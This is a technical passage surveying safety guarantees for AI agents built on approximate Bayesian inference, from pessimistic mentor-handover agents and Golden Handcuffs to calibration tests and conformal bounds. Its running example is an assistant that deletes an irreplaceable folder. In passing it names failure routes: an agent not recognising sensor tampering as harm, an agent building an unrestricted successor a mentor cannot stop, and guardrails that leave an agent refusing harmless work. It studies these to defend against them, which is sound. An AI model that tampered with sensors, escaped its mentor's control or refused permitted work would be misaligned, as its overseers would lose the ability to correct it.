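$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose all the predictors that training might start from are grouped by their training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because a coordinated pattern of errors is unlikely to arise by chance. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

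The theorem has the advantage of not requiring the predictor to match the posterior. But it does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as when an assistant deletes the folder because its predictor underestimated B.

Approximation errors might also all favor the same direction without any hidden goal. A training method that gives too little weight to rare hypotheses will do so on question after question, each time making harm look less likely than it is, and mistakes about rare cases add very little to the average loss. If that happens, predictors that consistently underestimate harm could be common among those with low loss, and the bound would be weak. Arguing that the two factors are small therefore requires evidence about how trained networks treat unlikely dangers.

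### Keeping a pessimistic copy of the world

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also leaves open how to prevent excessive caution, and suggests a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has such a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It hands control to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

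The second rule matters for safety because of the near-copy, which matches the true world-model except that all reward ends once some event $E$ occurs. Until $E$ occurs, the copy predicts exactly as well as the true model, so the ratio between their weights stays at its initial value. By the argument about inverse weights, the true model's weight does not fall too far, so neither does the copy's. While the copy is among the models the agent plans for, any plan that immediately causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or calls the mentor.

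An approximation that keeps at least $1/c$ of the copy's weight multiplies the bound on the failure probability by $c$. In the earlier example, a 1% failure probability required $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-9}$. With $c = 10$, it would require $1-\beta$ to be $10^{-10}$.

Many approximations include nothing that would preserve the copy. It differs from the true model only about something that has never happened, so no observation can favour one over the other. A network trained only to predict new observations would predict no better if it represented both models. A method that selects for shorter descriptions would discard the copy, because the copy needs extra instructions to recognise $E$. A particle filter would lose one of the two by chance.

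The harm guardrail has the same problem. One hypothesis may be that a sensor reports harm when harm has occurred, and another that "harm" means whatever the sensor records. The two agree as long as the sensor works. An exact agent with a low enough threshold would probably keep both and could refuse to tamper with the sensor, but an approximate agent that has merged them would not identify tampering as harmful.

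Cohen and Hutter describe an algorithm that computes the posterior only as precisely as necessary. It examines world-models in order of prior probability and stops once the remaining models cannot change which models belong in the set. This approximation is safe because it allows for the possibility that every unexamined model fits the history perfectly, but it is extremely slow. If the world produces one unpredictable bit at each step, a history of 1,000 steps has a probability of about $2^{-1000}$, and the algorithm must continue until the unexamined models have less prior weight than that. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only for very simple sets of models, but they hope that tractable approximations will preserve the results in practice, or perhaps even in theory.

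### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain similar caution from an agent that maximizes ordinary expected reward. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of high rewards, the agent expects familiar plans to keep earning them, so it sees little to gain from a new plan and a possible loss of $L$.

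The agent hands control to a mentor for one step whenever the expected value of its best plan is $-1$ or lower. It also hands over control at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, for a period that grows slowly over time. The first kind of handover depends on how much the agent might lose and the second follows a fixed schedule, whereas Mentee defers according to how much it expects to learn.

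The capability theorem implies that the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of its first $T$ steps. The share of time that mentors spend in control tends to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random handovers alone would leave a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and 26% around step one billion.

The safety theorem concerns events that a short program can recognise. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether $E$ has just occurred. If

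$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant, then the agent's own planning never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. Cohen and Hutter's result allows a small probability of failure that depends on the prior weight of the true world-model. This one has no such allowance, provided that the agent computes its expected values exactly.

The proof again uses hypotheses that fit all the data so far. Take any world-model that fits the history, and combine it with a short program that watches for $E$ and sets every later reward to $-L$ when $E$ first occurs. The agent's prior covers all such programs, with half as much weight for each extra bit. Suppose $E$ has just happened for the first time, and let $w$ be the combined weight of the hypotheses under which disaster follows. The expected value of the best plan is then at most

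$$(1-w)\times 1 - w\times L = 1-(L+1)\,w,$$

which is $-1$ or lower when $w$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. The same reasoning applies before the agent acts. If an action would cause $E$, its expected value is $-1$ or lower, so the agent either prefers another action or hands over to a mentor.

With $L$ at 1,000,000, the handover depends on a weight of two in a million on disaster. A total variation error of that size can raise the estimated value from $-1$ to $+1$, so that the agent goes ahead. The designer can compensate by multiplying $L+1$ by $c$ if the approximation keeps at least $1/c$ of the weight on disaster, but no value of $L$ is high enough if it drops the disaster hypotheses altogether.

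A stronger guarantee relies on even smaller weights. An $L$ of 1,000,000 covers only events whose description, including the proof's fixed overhead, fits into about 19 bits, less than three characters of text. A description of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, requires $L$ to be above $10^{301}$, and the agent must then track weights near $10^{-301}$. A prior written in a richer language could shorten the description. For example, if the language had a built-in term for "irreplaceable file", describing the loss of one would take few bits. But the designers would have to anticipate which concepts matter, and the theorem is appealing because it doesn't require that.

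Raising $L$ also weakens the evidence that the agent will be useful. Suppose $L$ is 1,000,000, there is one mentor, and the true world-model has a prior weight of one in a million. The theorem's bound on the agent's shortfall then becomes informative only after about $10^{41}$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the expected number of safety handovers is 1.4 billion. A real agent might do far better than these upper limits, but a designer couldn't use them to show that it will.

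Ebtekar and Cohen state that the agent isn't computable, because no program can always determine whether the handover condition holds. Considering only events that a program can decide quickly, as Cohen and Hutter do, would help, but the resulting algorithm would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen cite research suggesting that neural networks succeed because they approximate this kind of prediction over all programs, and say engineers might therefore adapt existing training methods. But a network that predicts well may not preserve the tiny weights that the handover depends on.

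The design has other limits. It treats beneficial novelty like any other novelty, so the agent may be unable to achieve a good outcome that its mentors could not reach. Its protection also weakens once mentors have caused $E$ often enough, because the agent may then cause it as well. Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took over the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

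## Testing an implemented agent and correcting for inference error

To apply any of these guarantees to a real agent, a designer needs to know how far the agent's approximate posterior is from the exact one. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, notes that the exact posterior is unavailable for almost any real-world simulator. Engineers therefore rely on indirect tests, most of which can miss the kind of error that makes the assistant delete the folder.

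### Comparison with exact inference on small problems

The most direct test is to shrink the problem until exact inference is possible, then run both methods. With 1,024 hypotheses, as in the exploding bandit, a program can compare every approximate weight with the exact one. The comparison would show that the assistant had dropped hypothesis B. It also gives the factor $c$ by which the approximation shrinks each hypothesis's weight, which the harm guardrail needs.

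*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes a recent example, the "Bayesian wind tunnels" of Agarwal, Dalal and Misra. In these controlled tasks, the researchers compared the predictions of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with exact posterior predictions. The results show that a trained network can approximate Bayesian prediction in such tasks, but not that a language model does so with ordinary text.

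Accuracy on a small problem may not carry over to a large one. A Markov chain of 10,000 steps can visit every hypothesis in a space of 1,024 several times, but it can reach at most one in $10^{46}$ of the reward functions in a space with 50 features and ten possible weights per feature. Small problems are therefore better for finding programming errors than for measuring the inference error of a full-sized agent.

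### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that works at full size and needs no exact posterior:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate the evidence that the agent would see if it were true.
3. Run the approximate inference on that evidence and draw $L$ hypotheses from the result.
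4. Choose a quantity, such as the value of an action, and count how many of the draws have a lower value than the true hypothesis does. This count is the rank of the truth.

After many repetitions, the engineer plots the ranks. If the inference is exact, the true hypothesis is one more draw from the posterior, so every rank from 0 to $L$ is equally likely and the plot is flat. Too many very low and very high ranks mean the approximation is too narrow on average, as a factorized Gaussian often is. Too many middle ranks mean it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. Talts and colleagues warn against testing with only one true hypothesis, because a correct posterior sometimes misses the truth by chance, while one that is far too wide nearly always includes it.

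A rank plot can look flat even when the assistant wrongly drops a rare hypothesis. Suppose the assistant gives B a prior probability of 0.01 and wrongly drops B whenever it sees the owner throw away a file. The engineer runs 10,000 simulations, ranks the draws by whether B is true, breaks ties at random, and sorts the ranks into 20 bins of about 500. B is true and the owner throws away a file in about 18 simulations, and all 18 land in the top bin, which rises to about 517. The engineer would not notice this rise, because each bin varies by about 22 by chance.

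A test aimed at B works better. A single simulation in which B is true but the assistant has ruled it out proves an error, and about 1,700 simulations have a 95% chance of including one. But each simulation needs its own inference run, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that this takes substantial computation. If each run lasts ten minutes, 1,700 take almost twelve days on one machine. A network trained to output the posterior is much faster to test.

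Errors can also cancel across simulations. An assistant that ignores the evidence and always reports the prior gives B too much weight when the owner throws away a file and too little when the owner doesn't, but over many simulations the distribution of ranks is exactly flat. Modrák, Moon and colleagues solved this problem in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) by ranking quantities that depend on the evidence as well as the hypothesis. The most useful of these was the likelihood. Whatever the owner does, the true hypothesis tends to give it a higher probability than draws from the prior do, so both errors raise the rank. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) still lists cancellation as a limitation of calibration tests, which is true of the tests that rank hypotheses without the evidence.

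An agent in use has seen one particular history, and good average performance is weak evidence of good performance on that history. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates from hypotheses that are plausible given the evidence already observed. This makes the test more relevant, but the engineer has to draw those hypotheses from the approximate posterior. If that posterior has already lost B, no simulation will contain B and the test will miss the loss. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses simulations to correct the approximation's uncertainty intervals as well as to check them. Widening an interval would help a factorized Gaussian more than a list of samples that lacks B.

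None of these versions tests the model of people, because the simulator and the inference both use it. If real owners throw away files for reasons the model leaves out, the assistant can pass every test and still misread the owners.

### The Pareto k diagnostic

A faster check for variational fits uses only the agent's actual evidence. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (*Yes, but Did It Work?*, 2018) draw hypotheses from the fitted distribution $q$ and compute the ratio of the posterior to $q$ for each, as in importance sampling. The posterior's unknown normalizing constant doesn't affect the test. If $q$ gives some region too little probability, the few draws that land there have very large ratios. Yao and colleagues fit a standard heavy-tailed curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the largest ratios and report its shape parameter $k$, which is larger when the tail is heavier. They consider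 the fit close enough if $k$ is below 0.5, usable if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above that. In a model that classified cancers from 7,129 measurements on each of 72 samples, the variational fit took minutes where a Markov chain took hours, but it missed a second peak in the posterior, and $k$ was 9.8.

For a factorized Gaussian fitted to two correlated Gaussian weights, a short calculation shows that $k$ equals the absolute value of the correlation. The test correctly rejects the fit at a correlation of 0.95 but accepts it at 0.69. If harm occurs when one weight is more than two standard deviations below its mean, the accepted fit gives a probability of harm of 0.29% instead of 2.3%, which underestimates the risk about eightfold.

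The test can also miss an entire peak. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability in one peak and 20% in another, far away. If a Gaussian covers only one peak, almost all its draws have the same ratio, so $k$ is about 0. The assistant that has dropped B has the same problem, because all its draws are A and so have the same ratio. Yao and colleagues suggest starting the optimizer from several widely spread points, and note that simulation-based calibration may detect the missing peak because it draws its true hypotheses from the prior.

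Researchers have since had mixed results. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) uses 0.7 as its threshold for accepting a fit. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates the distances of exploding stars, did not find $k$ effective for judging its estimates. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the ratios as weights to correct its estimates of risk, and minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ partly because this makes the weights better behaved. But weights can look well behaved because $q$ has missed a peak, and reweighting cannot restore a hypothesis that never appears in the samples from $q$.

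### Predictable drift in beliefs

An exact agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a test that needs neither the posterior nor the right answers. It records a belief $b$ before and after the agent considers some evidence, and fits the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \text{noise}.$$

Exact updating gives a slope $\beta_1$ of zero. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to become stronger whatever the evidence, and a negative slope means that the agent overreacts to evidence and then moves its beliefs back.

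Noise in the reported beliefs can also produce a negative slope, because a belief that is too high by chance will probably be lower next time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to a language-model agent and corrects for this noise by using the belief from one step earlier. It also compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Under exact updating, the two are equal on average.

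Networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction do fairly well on such tests. *Position* (2025) found that their predictions became slightly too narrow over the first few steps and then stopped drifting. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) looks for ways to stabilize the beliefs of language models, because beliefs that don't drift converge to a limit that can serve as a well-defined posterior.

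An assistant that always gives B a probability of zero passes this test. Drift in the probability of a rare hypothesis is also hard to detect. The assistant that rounds probabilities below 0.001 to zero lowers its belief in B by an average of 0.00036 per update, while the belief varies by about 0.005. An engineer would need about 1,400 simulated updates from the same starting belief for an 80% chance of detecting the drift. When the agent can make only a few possible observations, it is better to compute its belief after each one and take the weighted average directly.

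### Planting a rare hazard

An engineer can test for a particular hazard by constructing a history for which the exact probability of B is known to be 0.002, running the inference many times with fresh random seeds, and recording the weight on B each time. If 59 independent runs all keep at least half the correct weight, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs on this history would do so. This is direct evidence about the factor $c$ for this hazard.

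The weight is more informative than the action. An assistant might leave the folder alone because its planner never evaluated deletion, and then delete it after a planner upgrade.

Planting the hazard is safer than waiting for it to appear at random. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random at various rates. At the three lowest rates, no tool failed in any of the 90 test conditions because there were too few trials. On a graph, this looks the same as a model that has stopped reacting to failures. The paper recommends counting the failures in each condition before interpreting the result.

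Planting hazards in a test checks the agent only against hazards that somebody has thought of, and only in the form they planted. For example, an assistant might keep the hypothesis that a folder holds irreplaceable records but drop the one that an email would end a friendship.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a designer wants to show that the agent fails in fewer than one decision in 10,000, without knowing what causes the failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials would be $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05, so

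$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p = 1/10{,}000$, the designer needs 29,956 trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 299 trials for $p = 1/100$ and notes that a well-known set of 520 harmful prompts is large enough for that. For $p = 1/1{,}000{,}000$, the designer needs about 3 million.

An agent that meets the required failure rate may still fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. An agent that passes may still fail 100 times in a million decisions.

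The calculation also requires independent trials drawn from the conditions in which the assistant will actually be used. If the assistant reuses one stored list of samples, 30,000 trials amount to a single test of that list. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports from AI developers and found counts that do not fit the formula. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one Google count treated a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of situations the system will operate in.

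Planting hazards can reduce the number of trials needed. If failures happen only when B is true, and B is true in at most 1% of real cases, a failure rate below one in 100 on B cases implies a rate below one in 10,000 overall. Showing this takes 299 trials without a failure instead of 30,000. The reduction depends on knowing how common B is and that failures have no other cause. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* points out more generally that evaluations which detect no bad behaviour do not guarantee safety. Where testing is not enough, designers can limit the damage with protections outside the posterior, such as Carey's separately verified shutdown module or a handover to a mentor.

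### Safety margins and broader approximations

If the designer has a bound on the approximation error, the simplest correction is a safety margin. With a total variation error of at most $\delta$ and a range of values $R$, an estimated value above $R\delta$ guarantees that the true expected value is positive. In the folder case, an error bound of 0.0005 requires an estimate above 0.5, so the assistant deletes the folder only if its weight on B is below about 0.0005. An error bound of 0.002 requires an estimate above 2, but deletion is never worth more than 1, so the assistant would never delete anything, even with overwhelming evidence that the files were junk.

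A designer can instead fit a broader approximation by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which guards against missing peaks but is harder to compute. *safe ML*, a set of research notes, points out that a broad approximation may also give positive probability to things the prior rules out, which an exact posterior never does. For example, if the designers ruled out the possibility that losing irreplaceable records is good, a broad Gaussian could still give it positive probability.

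### Fitting the approximation to the decision

The folder decision depends only on whether the weight on B is above or below 1/1001, so an approximation that gets this right could be wrong about everything else and still be safe. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) builds on this idea by choosing the approximation according to the losses at stake.

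Their example is a nuclear power plant of unknown temperature. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the point of meltdown. A Gaussian that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ ignores the small peak. One that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ matches the overall mean and spread but still underestimates the risk of meltdown. Either approximation leads the operator to keep the plant running when the exact posterior says to shut it down. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues measure the error of $q$ by the extra loss it causes:

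$$d(p,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\text{loss of the best action under } q] - \mathbb{E}_p[\text{loss of the best action under } p].$$

For an assistant that can only delete the folder or leave it, this measure is 0 whenever $q$ gives B a probability above 1/1001 and 1.002 whenever the probability is lower. Unlike KL divergence, it is unaffected by errors that don't change the assistant's choice.

The measure still requires the posterior, so Lacoste-Julien and colleagues propose an algorithm that alternates between two steps. Let $M$ be a constant larger than any possible loss. The first step fits $q$ to the posterior after multiplying each hypothesis's weight by $M$ minus the current action's loss under that hypothesis. The second step picks the action with the highest average value of $\log(M - \text{loss})$ under $q$. In their classification experiments, the method improved on ordinary approximate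 inference, most clearly when one kind of mistake was much worse than the other.

In the folder example, the algorithm can settle on the wrong action. With $M = 1001$ and deletion as the starting action, the first step multiplies A's weight by 1002 and B's by 1, which leaves B with about two millionths of the total. Deletion then looks best, so the algorithm keeps it. If it starts from doing nothing, it correctly stays there. With $M = 10{,}000$ it reaches the right answer from either start, but as $M$ grows the method approaches ordinary variational inference. A designer who uses it should start from the most cautious action.

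Later work has made the approach more flexible. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) applies it to decisions with a continuous range of outcomes. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) corrects a network's predictions after inference, whichever inference method produced them. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) aims for loss estimates that are accurate on average for the decisions an agent takes. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (2026) develops a general theory of approximations that preserve a given decision. It separately measures whether a restricted family of approximations can support the decision and how efficiently that family uses information.

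All these methods work only if we know in advance which decision the agent will face. An approximation fitted to the decision about the folder might be useless for deciding whether to send an email, and a general assistant faces too many kinds of decisions for us to fit an approximation to each.

### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

Most approximations treat the result of a shortened calculation as if the calculation were complete. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues, 2022) instead adds the uncertainty that comes from stopping early. Predicting with a Gaussian process requires solving a large system of equations, and the work grows with the cube of the number of data points. The paper's method, IterGP, solves the system one step at a time and keeps a probability distribution over the part not yet solved. Its variance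 is the exact posterior variance plus a term for the missing computation. IterGP can compute this sum even though each term is too hard to compute separately, and the work grows only with the square of the number of data points.

The reported variance is never below the exact variance, and it bounds the worst-case error of the estimate relative to the size of the function being learned. For example, suppose an agent has 100 noisy measurements of one quantity, and the prior variance and noise variance are both 1. If it processes ten measurements one by one and stops, it reports a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of the exact 0.10, because it ignores the other 90. If its first step processes the sum of all 100, it reaches the exact answer in that step, so a good choice of steps makes the extra uncertainty much smaller.

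In safe Bayesian optimization, this error favors safety, because a larger standard deviation makes the algorithm reject more settings. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2024), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, found that the most common version can be far too cautious. They proved that a well-calibrated equation solver gives a well-calibrated Gaussian process, and built a version that works well when the agent needs predictions at only a few points. *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) made the computation grow linearly with the amount of data. *Affine Tracing* (2026) describes this approach to Gaussian processes as an emerging use of such solvers.

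The guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process is the right model. A Gaussian posterior has a single peak, so it cannot represent a small, separate chance of disaster like B, however accurately it accounts for its computation. The 2024 work also leaves models with non-Gaussian noise, such as models of a person's choice between two options, for future research.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds take the approximate posterior as given and limit its average loss on new cases. As *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) explains, the distribution $q$ in such a bound need not come from Bayes' rule at all. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states a common version. Suppose losses have a range of $C$, the designer has $n$ independent cases with known outcomes, and $\lambda$ is a positive number chosen beforehand. With probability at least $1-d$,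 every $q$ satisfies

$$\text{loss on new cases} - \text{loss on the } n \text{ cases} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda C^2}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P) + \log(1/d)}{\lambda},$$

where $P$ is the prior and both losses are averages. The agent can therefore use any inference method, but it pays a penalty for moving far from the prior.

The bound is weak when the stakes are high. In the folder case, where $C$ is 1001, the designer needs about 1.5 million cases to bring the right-hand side down to 1 with 95% confidence, even with the best $\lambda$. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) replaces the limit on the range with a limit on the average squared loss. This could require far fewer cases when disasters are rare, but the designer has to know in advance how rare they are.

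The bound also applies to an agent that uses Thompson sampling with $q$, not to one that maximizes expected value over all of $q$. Since it limits only the average loss, a few people could still bear all the losses.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits how often the agent's loss estimates are too low. The designer collects past cases with known outcomes and records how far the agent underestimated the loss in each. The designer then finds the shortfall that only a fraction $\alpha$ of cases exceed, adjusts it slightly for the number of cases, and adds it to every future estimate. The actual loss in the next case will exceed the corrected estimate with probability at most $\alpha$, however poor the approximate posterior is.

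This error rate is an average over all cases. Suppose B is true for 0.2% of folders, the assistant has dropped B, and $\alpha$ is 1%. The assistant's estimates are right for 99.8% of folders, so the correction will almost certainly be zero. The assistant then deletes every irreplaceable folder and still satisfies the guarantee. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.1% requires at least 999 past cases and will usually produce a correction of 1001, which stops the assistant from deleting anything.

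The method assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent that chooses its own actions easily breaks this assumption, because it tends to pick the options whose risks it has underestimated. The assumption can also fail because people change their behaviour in response to the agent.

Several recent methods relax the assumption or build on it:

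- *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) limits the probability of treating somebody whom the treatment would harm, using data from randomized experiments.
- *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a policy known to be safe to set how far a new policy may depart from it. Designers may have to recalibrate if the situations change.
- *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) reweights past cases when they come from a different policy.
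- *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that each policy update breaks exchangeability when others react to the agent. It widens its safety margin in proportion to the change in policy, which requires a known limit on how strongly others can react.

*Conformal Policy Control* suits a value learner best because the agent can calculate exactly how its new policy differs from the safe one. But the safe policy's data must include enough examples of harm to learn from, and a policy that never deletes irreplaceable records provides no examples of what happens when an agent deletes them.

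### Mixing in the prior

A designer who fears that the approximation will drop hypotheses can give each of them a minimum weight. One way is to replace the approximate posterior $q$ with a mixture of $q$ and the prior $P$:

$$q'(\theta) = (1-m)\,q(\theta) + m\,P(\theta).$$

Each hypothesis then keeps a probability of at least $m$ times its prior. The table shows the effect on an assistant that has dropped B, which had a prior probability of 0.01.

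| Share of the prior, $m$ | Weight on B | Expected value of deleting | Choice if it cannot ask | Choice if asking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | delete | delete |
| 2% | 0.0002 | +0.80 | delete | ask |
| 5% | 0.0005 | +0.50 | delete | ask |
| 10% | 0.001 | −0.001 | refrain | ask |

Mixing in 10% of the prior barely restores the correct refusal. If B had started at 0.005, the designer would have needed to mix in 20%. An assistant that can ask the owner needs only a little over 1%.

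The mixture also limits what the assistant can learn. Once the owner has thrown away two files, the exact probability of B is 0.0004, and an exact agent that could not ask would delete the folder for an expected gain of 0.6. With 10% of the prior mixed in, the weight on B never falls below 0.001, so an assistant that cannot ask refuses to delete the folder no matter how many files the owner throws away. An assistant that can ask loses only 0.1, by asking an unnecessary question before it deletes the folder.

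If the agent mixes the prior into the belief it carries forward, instead of only into the belief it acts on, later evidence can lower the prior's weight again. A particle filter could do this by adding fresh particles from the prior at each step. But the agent then loses some of what it had learned, about two thirds of it if the prior is mixed in at 10% weight for ten steps without new evidence.

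The correction does not work for the guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm from any credible theory. Mixing in 10% of the prior gives each of the bandit's 1,024 equally likely theories a weight of at least $0.1/1024$, or about 0.0001, whatever the evidence. For a 5% chance of failure, the guardrail's theorem requires a threshold below 0.00005. The true theory therefore always stays credible, but so does every theory that the data have refuted. As a result, the guardrail never becomes less cautious than it was at the first step, when a 10% limit on risk left no acceptable arm in 57% of episodes.

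Reducing the prior's share of the mixture does not help. If the weight it adds is well below the credibility threshold, a theory that the approximation has dropped does not count as credible, and the mixture gives no protection. The mixture assigns the same minimum weight to a theory that the evidence has ruled out and to one that the approximation has dropped by mistake, so no threshold can separate them.
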